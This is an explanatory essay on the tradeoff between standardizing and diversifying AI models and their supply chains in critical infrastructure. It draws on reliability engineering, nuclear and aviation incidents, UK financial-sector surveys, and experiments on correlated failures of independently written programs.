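# Diversity versus standardization in infrastructure that depends on AI

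## The choice between one design and several

Diversity is the use of differently designed components for the same job, so that one defect does not affect them all. Standardization is the use of the same component, or the same interface, in many places. A single well-tested design is easier to verify, patch and oversee, but several designs are less likely to fail all at once. Engineers of aircraft, nuclear plants and computer networks have weighed this tradeoff for decades, and hospitals, banks and utilities that run on AI models now face the same choice.

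In a hypothetical country, a thousand hospitals each see 200 emergency patients a day and want an AI model for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They could all buy the same model, or four suppliers could each serve 250 hospitals.

If every hospital uses the same model, a health ministry can put all its testers on one product, and a nurse who changes hospitals already knows how to read the scores. When one hospital reports a fault, the supplier can correct it once for all of them. With four models, the ministry has to split its testers or pay for four times as many, and correcting a fault in one model doesn't fix the other three.

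Suppose the single model gives heavy weight to pulse. Beta blockers are heart drugs that slow the pulse, so a patient who takes them and develops sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) may never show the racing pulse that usually goes with it. The model will rank that patient too low. If one emergency patient in a thousand fits this description, the thousand hospitals misjudge a total of 200 patients a day, all in the same way.

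If the hospitals were split among four models and only one had the blind spot, the number of misjudged patients would fall to 50 a day. But the other three models will have blind spots of their own, and if each model misjudges a different one patient in a thousand, the total is again 200 a day. The country is then arguably worse off, because investigators can spot 200 cases with one cause more easily than four sets of 50 with four causes. On the other hand, hospitals with different models can compare results. When a transferred patient gets a low score at one hospital and a high score at the next, a doctor has a reason to ask why, whereas hospitals that shared one model would all give the same wrong answer.

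The comparison is different for sudden failures. Suppose each supplier has a one-in-fifty chance each year of sending out an update that disables its model for a day. With a single supplier, all thousand hospitals lose their triage scores on the same day about once in fifty years. With four suppliers, at least one group of 250 loses them about once in thirteen years. Both arrangements average 20 hospital outages a year (1,000 × 1/50, or 4 × 250 × 1/50). But when only 250 hospitals go down, the other 750 can take ambulances and lend staff, which is impossible when all thousand go down. The chance that all four suppliers fail in the same year is (1/50)⁴, or about one in six million, if the failures are independent. That is a strong assumption, because separately built systems tend to share more mistakes than they would if their failures were independent.

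The case for splitting hospitals among four models depends on how harm grows with the number of hospitals affected at once. If each outage does the same damage however many others happen that day, four models do no better on average than one and cost more to oversee. If total damage grows faster than the number of hospitals affected, because spare capacity elsewhere runs out, the split may be worth the extra cost.

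### Why identical copies do not protect against a design defect

Redundancy means having more components than a job needs, so that the others can do the job if one fails. Dividing the hospitals among four models does not provide redundancy, because each hospital still has only one model. A hospital would gain redundancy if it kept a second model on standby or used one to score every patient alongside the first. The second model could be an identical copy of the first or have a different design. Engineers call the use of different designs dissimilar redundancy.

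Identical copies protect well against wear and accidents. Suppose a pump has a one in a thousand chance of failing when an operator calls on it, which is its probability of failure on demand. If two such pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The probabilities can be multiplied because the causes are local. A bearing wears out in one pump or a pipe bursts next to it, but the other pump has its own bearing and pipe.

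If two identical pumps each fail on one demand in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in a million. A design defect breaks that independence, because every copy has it and the same conditions trigger it in each. Let *p* be the chance that a pump fails independently on a given demand, and *q* the chance that the demand triggers a defect common to both. The pair then fails with a probability of roughly *q* + *p*². If *q* is one in ten thousand, the total is about 1.01 in ten thousand, a hundred times worse than if the failures were independent. Adding a third identical pump shrinks *p*² to *p*³ but leaves *q* unchanged, so the total barely moves. Reliability engineers describe this problem with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners.

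Identical backups help least with software failures, because software does not wear out and every copy has the same flaws. Two servers running the same triage model protect a hospital if one power supply fails, but both will rank a patient on beta blockers too low. Many language models choose their words with some randomness, so running the same model again can occasionally catch a slip, but it is unlikely to correct an error that comes from what the model learned.

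A common-cause failure (also called a common-mode failure in older texts) is the failure of several components from one shared cause, such as a design defect, a flood, a bad maintenance procedure or a stolen administrator password. Using different designs helps against only some of these causes. For example, if two triage models run in the same server room, a flood there stops both, even if their designs are very different.

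A monoculture is a population of systems that share one design and therefore its defects. The term comes from farming and describes the whole population, not any single site, so a monoculture can arise without anyone choosing it. Each of the thousand hospitals could run a careful tender and pick the best model on the market, but if they all pick the same one, the result is the same as if the ministry had ordered it.

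### The layers at which a system can be uniform or varied

So far "the model" has meant the whole product, but a triage service has many parts, including several that the hospital cannot see. Suppose the four suppliers all start from the same foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains once and that other companies then build into many products. The hospitals would see four brands, contracts and screens, but the products may well share the defects they inherited from that model. Whether a system is a monoculture therefore depends on which layer one examines.

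| Layer | What it is in the triage service | What can go wrong everywhere if the layer is uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The agreed rules by which the patient-record system and the model exchange data | The rules have no field for current medicines, so no model receives them |
| Implementation | The particular software that follows those rules | A bug reads a temperature in Fahrenheit as Celsius |
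| Model | The trained model that produces the urgency score | A blind spot, such as the patient on beta blockers |
| Safety filter | A safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content | The filter blocks notes about drug overdoses |
| Training data | The records and text from which the model learned | The records contain too few children, or copy an old error in diagnosis |
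| Cloud | The rented data centres that run the model | An outage or a failed login service |
| Chips | The processors, and the software that drives them | A fault in a widely used software library, or a halt in supply |

A system can be uniform at one layer and varied at another, sometimes deliberately. If every triage model accepts patient data in the same format, a hospital can replace one model with another, so a uniform interface makes it easier to use a variety of models. The opposite mixture, varied products on a shared base, is easier to create by accident.

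Starling, a British bank, is building an AI system that avoids the large global providers at some layers but not at others. It is developing its own foundation model, which it will train on more than 15 billion of its customers' transactions, as The Paypers reported in *Starling, NVIDIA build AI model on UK sovereign cloud*. Civo, a British cloud company, provides the data centres for training and hosting. Civo's chief executive presented the project as evidence that banks need not depend on a handful of global providers. The project supports his claim at the layers of model, data and cloud. But Civo's data centres use Nvidia's processors, and Starling is building the model with Nvidia's software libraries, from a template that Nvidia wrote. A fault in those libraries could affect Starling along with much of the rest of the industry.

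Using different models does not rule out simultaneous failure, either. Officials of the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) co-chair a discussion group called the AI Consortium. In February 2026, its members noted that speed, greater autonomy and shared dependencies can produce correlated failures within and between firms even where the underlying models differ (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They also said that firms have little control over updates from outside vendors, which often come at short notice. This is the same risk as the bad update in the hospital example, and in finance a single vendor may serve many competing firms.

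### How concentrated the suppliers are

Finance has unusually direct data on its AI suppliers. The Bank of England and the FCA periodically survey financial firms about their use of AI, and 118 firms answered the third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Each firm listed its top three outside providers for each of cloud computing, models and data. The three most-named cloud providers accounted for 73% of all those named, slightly less than in 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, the top three's share rose from 18% to 44% for models and from 25% to 33% for data.

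These are shares of the names that firms listed, not shares of use. If 100 firms each named three suppliers, for example, a 44% share would mean that 132 of the 300 names belonged to the three leading model suppliers, or about 1.3 per firm. A firm that sends nearly all its work to one supplier and a little to two others counts the same as a firm that divides its work evenly. A supplier's name also does not identify the model in use, because one supplier can sell several models and two suppliers can resell the same one. The firms seemed aware of the difficulty. They listed "embedded or 'hidden' models" among the risks that they expected to grow most over three years, and 46% said that they only partly understood the AI technologies they used.

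The exposure was also limited in 2024. Outside companies had supplied a third of the firms' AI applications, and foundation models made up 17%. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees and usually learns from much smaller, more specialised data than a language model does.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin summarised the results in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, now made up 56% of reported systems. The top three cloud and computing providers held 79% of reported relationships. Among providers of model APIs, the connections through which customers send requests to a model that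 someone else hosts, the top three held 54%. Outside suppliers accounted for 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated as most important to their business. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

The last step in the rise from 18% to 44% to 54% is less certain than the one before it. As Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 of 196 participating firms that completed the full questionnaire. "Model providers" in 2024 and "model API providers" in 2026 may not be quite the same category. Concentration has still most likely increased somewhat, since more of the firms' AI now comes from outside.

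Lack of choice does not explain reliance on a single model. In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some given price rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and a model usually held such a position for only a few months. A hospital or bank that wants a second model can find one, but a count of developers does not show whether that model would make different mistakes.

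The lower layers offer fewer alternatives. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, at over 60% of the world market, based on 2025 estimates. The OECD brief on AI markets cites 74% for 2023. The figures come from different analysts, who probably defined the market differently, and neither separates AI work from ordinary computing.

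The chip industry is even more concentrated, and the concentration increases at each earlier step in the supply chain. Nvidia has over 80% of the market for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI computation, according to estimates in the OECD infrastructure report. Its software environment, CUDA, is in effect the industry standard, which makes it hard for users to switch to a rival's hardware. Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and its leadership said in 2024 that TSMC technology went into 99% of the world's AI processors. Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

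A buyer can therefore diversify at one step of the supply chain and still be dependent at the next. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all begun designing their own AI chips, and a service that runs partly on those chips has some protection against a fault in Nvidia's designs or in CUDA. But if TSMC's figure is right, almost none of these alternatives protects against a stoppage at TSMC.

The two kinds of dependence also differ in how quickly they cause harm. If TSMC's factories stopped tomorrow, chips already in data centres would keep working, and operators would feel the shortage over months as they tried to expand or replace equipment. An outage at a shared cloud provider, or a bad update to a shared model, would affect the thousand hospitals the same day.

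## What standardization makes easier

When hospitals share a model, a correction can reach a thousand of them in a day, just as a bad update can. Sharing a model also concentrates testing, pools experience and simplifies auditing.

### Testing one program instead of several

Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* quantifies the benefit of concentrated testing. If a program starts with *N* faults and programmers correct each one as soon as it causes a failure, the program's expected failure rate after *t* hours of running is at most *N*/(e·*t*), where e is about 2.718.

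If a fault causes *λ* failures an hour, the chance that nobody has found it after *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). If it is still there, it will go on causing *λ* failures an hour, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is *λ*·e^(−*λt*). This is small when *λ* is large, because the fault has almost certainly been found, and also when *λ* is small, because the fault does little harm even if it remains. The contribution is largest when *λ* = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e·*t*), so *N* faults together contribute at most *N*/(e·*t*).

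After 10,000 hours, a fault that causes a failure once in 100 hours has almost certainly been found and fixed. A fault that causes one once in a million hours has a 99% chance of surviving but hardly matters. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 hours, which has a 37% chance of surviving. Ten such faults give a ceiling of about 3.7 expected failures in 10,000 hours. If four versions of the program share the 10,000 hours, each gets 2,500. With ten faults in each version, the ceiling per version is about 15 expected failures in 10,000 hours, four times as high.

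These are ceilings, and how much splitting the hours raises the true failure rate depends on how failure rates vary among the faults. If they spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, the true rate also falls in proportion to 1/*t*, so splitting the hours four ways makes it four times higher. If they follow an exponential distribution, the true rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*², and the same split makes it sixteen times higher. Very early in testing, when few faults have been found, splitting the hours makes little difference. Bishop and Bloomfield estimated that for most realistic software the ceiling is less than ten times the true rate.

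They also compared the ceiling with real data. In one experiment, with 31 faults across three versions of a program, most failures came later than the ceiling implied. Only one came much earlier, and it was caused by a fault that a correction had introduced. Software in a family of telephone exchanges sometimes did more than ten times better than the ceiling, but it got worse again after long use, apparently because engineers were installing it at new sites where customers used it differently.

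The result assumes that correcting one fault leaves the others alone, that the mix of inputs stays the same, and that somebody notices and corrects every failure at once. Bishop and Bloomfield thought these assumptions most likely to hold for simple, mass-produced software. All three are doubtful for an AI triage model. Retraining can change its behaviour on patients it used to rank correctly, the mix of patients shifts with the seasons, and a nurse may never learn that the model ranked someone too low. If a fault has to cause *d* failures before anyone corrects it, Bishop and Bloomfield raise the ceiling to *N·d*/(e·*t*). If doctors trace only one in twenty misjudged patients back to the model, 10,000 hours of use count as only about 500. It is also unclear what counts as one fault in a trained model, so *N* is a guess. The formula is more useful for comparing one model with four than for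 predicting how often either will fail.

### Pooling the experience of every user

Hours of ordinary use also count towards *t* if users report failures to the supplier. A thousand hospitals running one model around the clock accumulate 10,000 hours in ten hours. If they are split evenly among four models, each model takes 40 hours to reach that total. The number of hospitals cancels out of the national failure rate, because more hospitals create more chances to fail but also reveal faults sooner. After a year, one model with ten faults would fail at most about once in 100 days nationwide, and four such models about once in 25 days. This calculation treats failures at different hospitals as independent, so it leaves out the case where one event triggers the same fault everywhere.

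The utility EDF runs France's nuclear reactors, which it built in a few standard series. On 21 October 2021, EDF informed the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, that ultrasonic inspections at the Civaux 1 reactor had detected signs of a defect in certain pipe welds. The pipes connect the main cooling circuit to the safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor after a major leak. EDF cut out sections and found stress corrosion, which is cracking that occurs when a susceptible metal is under stress in contact with a fluid. According to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system* (2021), EDF also shut down Civaux 2, found similar signs, and then decided to shut down the two reactors at Chooz, which have a similar design. These four reactors make up the entire N4 series.

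EDF's investigators came to see the layout of the pipes as a main factor in the corrosion. Hot water from the main circuit swirls some distance into the side pipe. If the swirl dies out in a horizontal stretch, hot water settles on top of cooler water, which heats the pipe unevenly and puts extra stress on the welds. Reactors of the same series share much of this layout. According to World Nuclear News' *French regulator gives update on corrosion issue*, twelve reactors were out of service because of the problem at one point in 2022: all four of the N4 series, five 1,300-megawatt reactors and three 900-megawatt reactors.

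The fleet produced 279 terawatt-hours in 2022, and EDF forecast 300 to 330 for the following year (Nuclear Engineering International, 2023). Corrosion explains only part of the low output, because EDF was also carrying out a major overhaul and catching up on maintenance delayed by the pandemic. Still, ASN said the episode showed how a generic problem in several reactors can affect the electricity supply, and noted that it had called for spare capacity to cover such an event as early as 2013.

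The shared design also made the problem easier to investigate and repair. EDF examined more than 70 welds in the laboratory, from only eight reactors, and used the results to plan inspections of the entire fleet (ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon affecting nuclear power reactors* (2022)). The four N4 reactors and the twelve reactors in the 1,300-megawatt P'4 series were the most susceptible, and the other series appeared to have low or very low susceptibility. EDF also developed an ultrasonic method suited to these cracks, and by November 2022 it had 20 sets of the equipment, 16 of them for work on site (EDF 2022). It decided to replace the most susceptible pipes on all sixteen reactors by the end of 2023, and some contractors trained their workers on full-scale mock-ups. Repair teams repaired 74 welds in 2022 and 228 in 2023, according to EDF's *Repair of welds with degradation due to stress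 corrosion*.

If every French reactor had had its own pipe layout, fewer might have had to close at the same time, but EDF would have had to find the susceptible places in each reactor separately. The differences between the series also helped, because investigators could compare layouts that cracked with layouts that mostly did not, and most reactors of the less susceptible series could stay in service. If every reactor had been an N4, investigators could not have made this comparison, and EDF might have had to shut the whole fleet.

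Experience from one unit applies to another only as far as the two are the same. Simon (2024), in *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, a presentation by an ASN director to the US nuclear regulator, described a crack 23 millimetres deep at the Penly 1 reactor, in piping whose walls are 20 to 25 millimetres thick. Builders had ground out and rewelded that joint during construction, so it no longer matched its neighbours. Simon added that temperatures inside the pipes vary even between plants of the same design. Repeating the repairs also did not improve every measure at once, as the workers' collective radiation dose per repaired weld rose by 7% between 2022 and 2023. Hospitals that run the same triage model would also differ in their local settings, record systems and patients, so a fault report from one might not apply to the next.

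### Correcting a defect everywhere

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, copied in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), lists the software design of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC) as a possible contributing factor. The ELAC moves the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

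Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked operators to take immediate precautions. The problem affected one type of ELAC hardware running one version of its software, L104, according to Airbus's alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warned that, in the worst case, the tail surfaces could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) barred affected aircraft from carrying passengers after 29 November until mechanics had replaced L104 with the earlier version, L103+. Airlines could fly an empty aircraft up to three times to get it to a place where they could do the work.

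About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus reported that by 1 December, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 still needed the change. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft needed it, at three hours of labour each. The FAA had issued its own emergency order on the same day as EASA, mostly by adopting EASA's. It justified applying one aircraft's fault to the rest by saying the condition was "likely to exist or develop on other products of the same type design". Regulators could not have made that inference if several unrelated flight computers had been in service, although a defect in any one of them would have put fewer aircraft at risk.

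Finding the defect took about ten times as long as removing it, and the exposed aircraft kept flying in the meantime. The repair was quick partly because the airlines could return to software that had already been in service, knew by part number which aircraft carried the suspect version, and could ground an aircraft for a few hours. These conditions do not always hold for AI. A bank that suspects it has "hidden" models inside products it bought, as firms in the 2024 UK survey did, cannot quickly comply with an order to replace one. An emergency department cannot stop receiving patients while its supplier fixes a model, so it needs a way to triage them without it.

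The defect had itself arrived with an update. Cosmic particles sometimes flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, and aircraft designers protect against this by comparing several computing channels or storing critical values in triplicate. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) guesses that L104 added a function without enough of this protection, though the investigation was still open. The security company CrowdStrike likewise sent its customers a faulty update in July 2024. An AI supplier that hosts its model on its own servers can switch every customer to a new version at once. It can therefore correct faults faster than airline mechanics can, but customers can return to an earlier version only if the supplier keeps one running.

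The A320 has also gone through several rounds of correction. The FAA had earlier required airlines to move from ELAC version L80 to L81, and later to L83 or L91. A later US Department of Transportation rule replaced these with L97+, which is better at detecting blocked angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order and allowed airlines to install later ELAC versions as well.

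### Giving auditors one system to examine

An auditor has to learn a system before testing it usefully. Suppose a health ministry can pay for 1,000 hours of auditing, and an auditor needs 150 hours to understand a triage model, including its data and settings. If the ministry uses one model, 850 hours remain for testing. If it uses four and divides the time equally, each gets 250 hours, which leaves 100 for testing. With seven, each gets about 143 hours, too few to understand any of them.

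Suppose also that each model has a fault, and that each hour of testing has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it. With one model, the auditor's chance of finding the fault is 1 − e^(−850/1,000), or 57%. With four models, the chance is about 10% for each. Hospitals keep any fault the auditor misses in their model, so on average about 430 of the thousand hospitals would keep a fault under one model and about 900 under four. But with one model the actual number is either zero or a thousand, whereas with four it will usually be 750 or a thousand. Suppliers also pay a fixed cost to have each design approved, which is another reason to have fewer designs.

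The calculation assumes that the auditor's tests can reveal the fault. If no test patient takes beta blockers, the auditor will miss the model's blind spot for them in 850 hours just as it would in 100, and every hospital will use a certified model that has the fault. Four models examined with the same tests may not all have that blind spot, but the auditor will miss it in every model that does.

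The French reactors had an inspection problem of this kind. The standard ultrasonic check on their pipes was meant mainly to find cracks from repeated heating and cooling, and it was less effective at detecting stress corrosion, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Counting the cost of cracking*. Inspectors at both Chooz reactors had detected signals in earlier ten-yearly checks but classified them as spurious, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2*. When EDF checked again, it found signs at Chooz B2 like those at Civaux, where it had confirmed stress corrosion by cutting out the metal and examining it in a laboratory. European regulators have since described it as good practice to test inspection methods on real stress corrosion cracks rather than artificial notches.

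A ministry can reduce the risk of a shared blind spot without buying more models by splitting the auditing between two teams that use different tests. Each team gets 500 hours and spends 150 learning the system, which leaves 350 each. The table compares the three arrangements for the same fault and for a similar one that only the second team's tests can reveal.

| Arrangement for 1,000 hours | Testing hours per model | Chance of finding a fault that any team's tests can reveal | Chance of finding a fault in the first team's blind spot |
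|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one team | 850 | 57% | 0% |
| Four models, one team | 100 | 10% | 0% |
| One model, two teams | 700 | 50% | 30% |

Using a second team lowers the chance of catching ordinary faults by seven percentage points and raises the chance of catching faults that the first team cannot see by thirty. The gain depends on the two teams testing differently. If both buy the same set of test patients from one supplier, the second team will mostly repeat the first team's work, and the 150 hours it spent getting to know the model will bring the ministry little benefit.

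## Why independently built versions fail together

Two teams of programmers can make the same mistakes even if they share nothing but the task. This is a problem for N-version programming, in which several teams or tools write the same program from one specification and a vote decides the output. The method is appealing because, if the versions failed independently, their failure probabilities would multiply, as they do for two independent pumps. Two versions that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would then fail together on only one in a million, and a developer could get very high reliability from two ordinary programs.

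The beta factor, *β*, is the share of failures that redundant versions have in common. If each version fails with probability *p*, shared failures have a probability of *βp*. With *p* at one in 1,000 and *β* at 10%, shared failures disable both versions once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often than the one in a million expected if the versions failed independently.

With a beta factor of 10%, a second version cuts the failure rate at most tenfold. If developers make each version ten times more reliable and *β* stays the same, the pair also becomes ten times more reliable, not a hundred times. The beta factor measures the share of failures that the versions have in common, but it doesn't explain why versions built by two teams that have never met fail on the same demands.

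### Inputs that are difficult for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee offered an explanation in 1985, which Bishop recounts in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995). If programmers are more likely to make mistakes that affect certain inputs, their versions will fail together on those inputs even if nobody copied anything.

Suppose each team's program is a random draw from all the programs that teams might write for one specification. The difficulty of an input *x*, written *θ*(*x*), is the share of those programs that fail on it. The probability that a randomly drawn program fails on a random input is then the mean difficulty, E[*θ*].

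Now take two teams that work separately. On one particular input, their failures really are independent, so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives E[*θ*²]. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so E[*θ*²] can be rewritten:

P(both fail) = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The first term is the product of the two versions' failure probabilities. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, two teams that use the same methods will therefore fail together more often, on average, than independence implies.

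Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and one program in ten fails on each of the remaining 1%. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000 (1/100 × 1/10), and two programs fail together on one input in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10). If the first program has failed, the input must have been difficult, so the second program has a one-in-ten chance of failing too. This gives a beta factor of 10%, even with no contact between the teams.

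The table keeps the failure rate of a single program at one in 1,000 and concentrates the difficulty in fewer and fewer inputs.

| Share of inputs that are difficult | Share of programs that fail on a difficult input | Both programs fail on |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 input in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 input in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 input in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | all | 1 input in 1,000 |

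In the last row, every program fails on the same inputs, so a second version adds no protection. An engineer who knew only that each program fails on one in 1,000 inputs could not tell which row applied.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs that could be drawn. A particular pair may share all of its failures or none.

### Choosing methods that find different inputs difficult

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989. They supposed that the two teams work by different methods, A and B, such as different programming languages or algorithms, so that an input can be difficult under one method and easy under the other. The chance that both versions fail on input *x* is then *θ*A(*x*) × *θ*B(*x*), and the average over all inputs is:

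P(both fail) = E[*θ*A] × E[*θ*B] + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B)

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and unlike variance, it can be negative. If the inputs that are difficult under A tend to be easy under B, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose again that each method has 1% of inputs on which one program in ten fails. If the difficult inputs are the same for both methods, a pair with one program from each method fails together on one input in 10,000. If half of the difficult inputs overlap, the rate is one in 20,000, and if none overlap, the two never fail together. The rate equals the one in a million expected from independent failures when only 1% of the inputs that are difficult under A are also difficult under B, which is the overlap that chance alone would produce. Switching methods can therefore remove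 nine tenths of the overlap and still leave the two programs failing together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Mixing methods is still a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tell which is better. Because (*θ*A − *θ*B)² is never negative, a mixed pair can't fail together more often than all-A and all-B pairs do on average. A mixed pair can, however, fail together more often than two versions made by the better method.

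Failures of separately written programs can also be negatively correlated, meaning they coincide less often than chance would predict. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection program for a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up study, researchers switched the faults in early versions of these programs on and off and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than chance would predict, and others far less often. In the strongly negative cases, one program's fault only ever caused a wrong 1 and the other's only ever caused a wrong 0. Since the correct answer is either 1 or 0, the two faults could never make both programs wrong at once.

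### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program, part of a simulated anti-missile system, read a set of radar points, checked fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results.

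The students received fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already undergone several million tests. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results differed. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about twenty years of service.

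Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs should have failed together by chance on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Students trained at different universities still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

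Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but all the students had to use a comparison function with limited precision, and in borderline cases the two methods gave different answers. More than one student also checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees means the same thing. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

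The omission of the 180-degree case closely fits Eckhardt and Lee's model. Few random triples of points lie close to a straight line, so the omission rarely matters, but it matters on the same inputs for everyone who made it.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped propose N-version programming in the 1970s, objected to the experiment along with several of his former students. They argued that the development process had been casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They thought stricter rules would have eliminated most of the faults before testing began.

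In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had been more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also said that UCLA's later flight-control experiment had counted identical faults but had never tested whether the programs failed independently. Counting identical faults can miss shared failures, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and variables, which left the teams less room to differ.

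The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson's side came from a group led by Eckhardt, then at NASA's Langley Research Center, which collected 20 programs from four universities and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics, and according to Knight and Leveson it reached the same conclusion about independence as they did. The group argued in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that the value of redundant programs depends on how far their design faults cause independent failures.

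The critics had a point about the size of the effect. Bishop thinks the interceptor program may be close to a worst case, because it combines many conditions with a logical OR, which gives "true" if any one of them is true. A mistake in one condition can therefore change the result only when all the other conditions are false, so programs with unrelated mistakes tend to fail on the same inputs.

To calculate the size of this effect, suppose two programs make internal errors independently, with probabilities *a* and *b*, and let *P*₀ be the chance that the other conditions are all false, so that an error shows. The visible failure rates are *aP*₀ and *bP*₀, so if the failures were independent, the joint rate would be *abP*₀². But errors show on the same inputs in both programs, so the true joint rate is *abP*₀, which is 1/*P*₀ times as high. If errors show on one input in ten, the programs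 fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Bishop reports that in the interceptor program this kind of masking could raise coincident failures by a factor of ten to a hundred or more.

Later experiments also supported the critics' view that a careful process reduces shared faults. Similar faults became rarer when project coordinators sent every correction of the specification to all the teams and checked that the teams had acted on it. Lyu, one of the critics, ran a flight-control experiment with He in which testers found no faults traceable to the specification after the acceptance tests. The experiment's twelve programs had two similar faults, compared with eight in Knight and Leveson's 27.

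Ordinary testing can make every version more reliable and still raise the beta factor, the proportion of failures that have a common cause. In a German experiment with reactor software, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but after acceptance testing 10 of the remaining 18 did. Testing had removed most of the coding mistakes but left most of the misunderstandings of the specification, which teams are more likely to share.

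Knight and Leveson said repeatedly that they had not condemned N-version programming. They said they had shown only that versions of one program did not fail independently, and that nobody should assume independence when calculating the reliability of a critical system. In practice, the US standard for the critical systems of airliners is about one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, testers would have to run a system for about 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

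### Thousands of programs for the same puzzle

Twenty-seven programs are too few to measure how difficulty varies from input to input. In 2008, van der Meulen and Revilla analysed tens of thousands of programs submitted to the UVa Online Judge, a website that automatically marks solutions to programming puzzles. They measured how much more reliable a pair of programs is than a single one, and whether writing the two in different languages helps. The programs tended to fail together, so pairing them improved reliability less than it would have if their failures had been independent.

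Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, rebuilt the human part of that study for three of the puzzles and confirmed the result. They then asked 14 language models to solve the same puzzles in C, C++, Java and Pascal, and paired the programs in every combination. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs were wrong, which assumes that someone can pick the right answer when the two disagree. To measure the improvement, they divided the failure rate of the average single program by that of the average pair. This ratio is the inverse of the beta factor, so a hundredfold improvement means that one failure in a hundred is shared.

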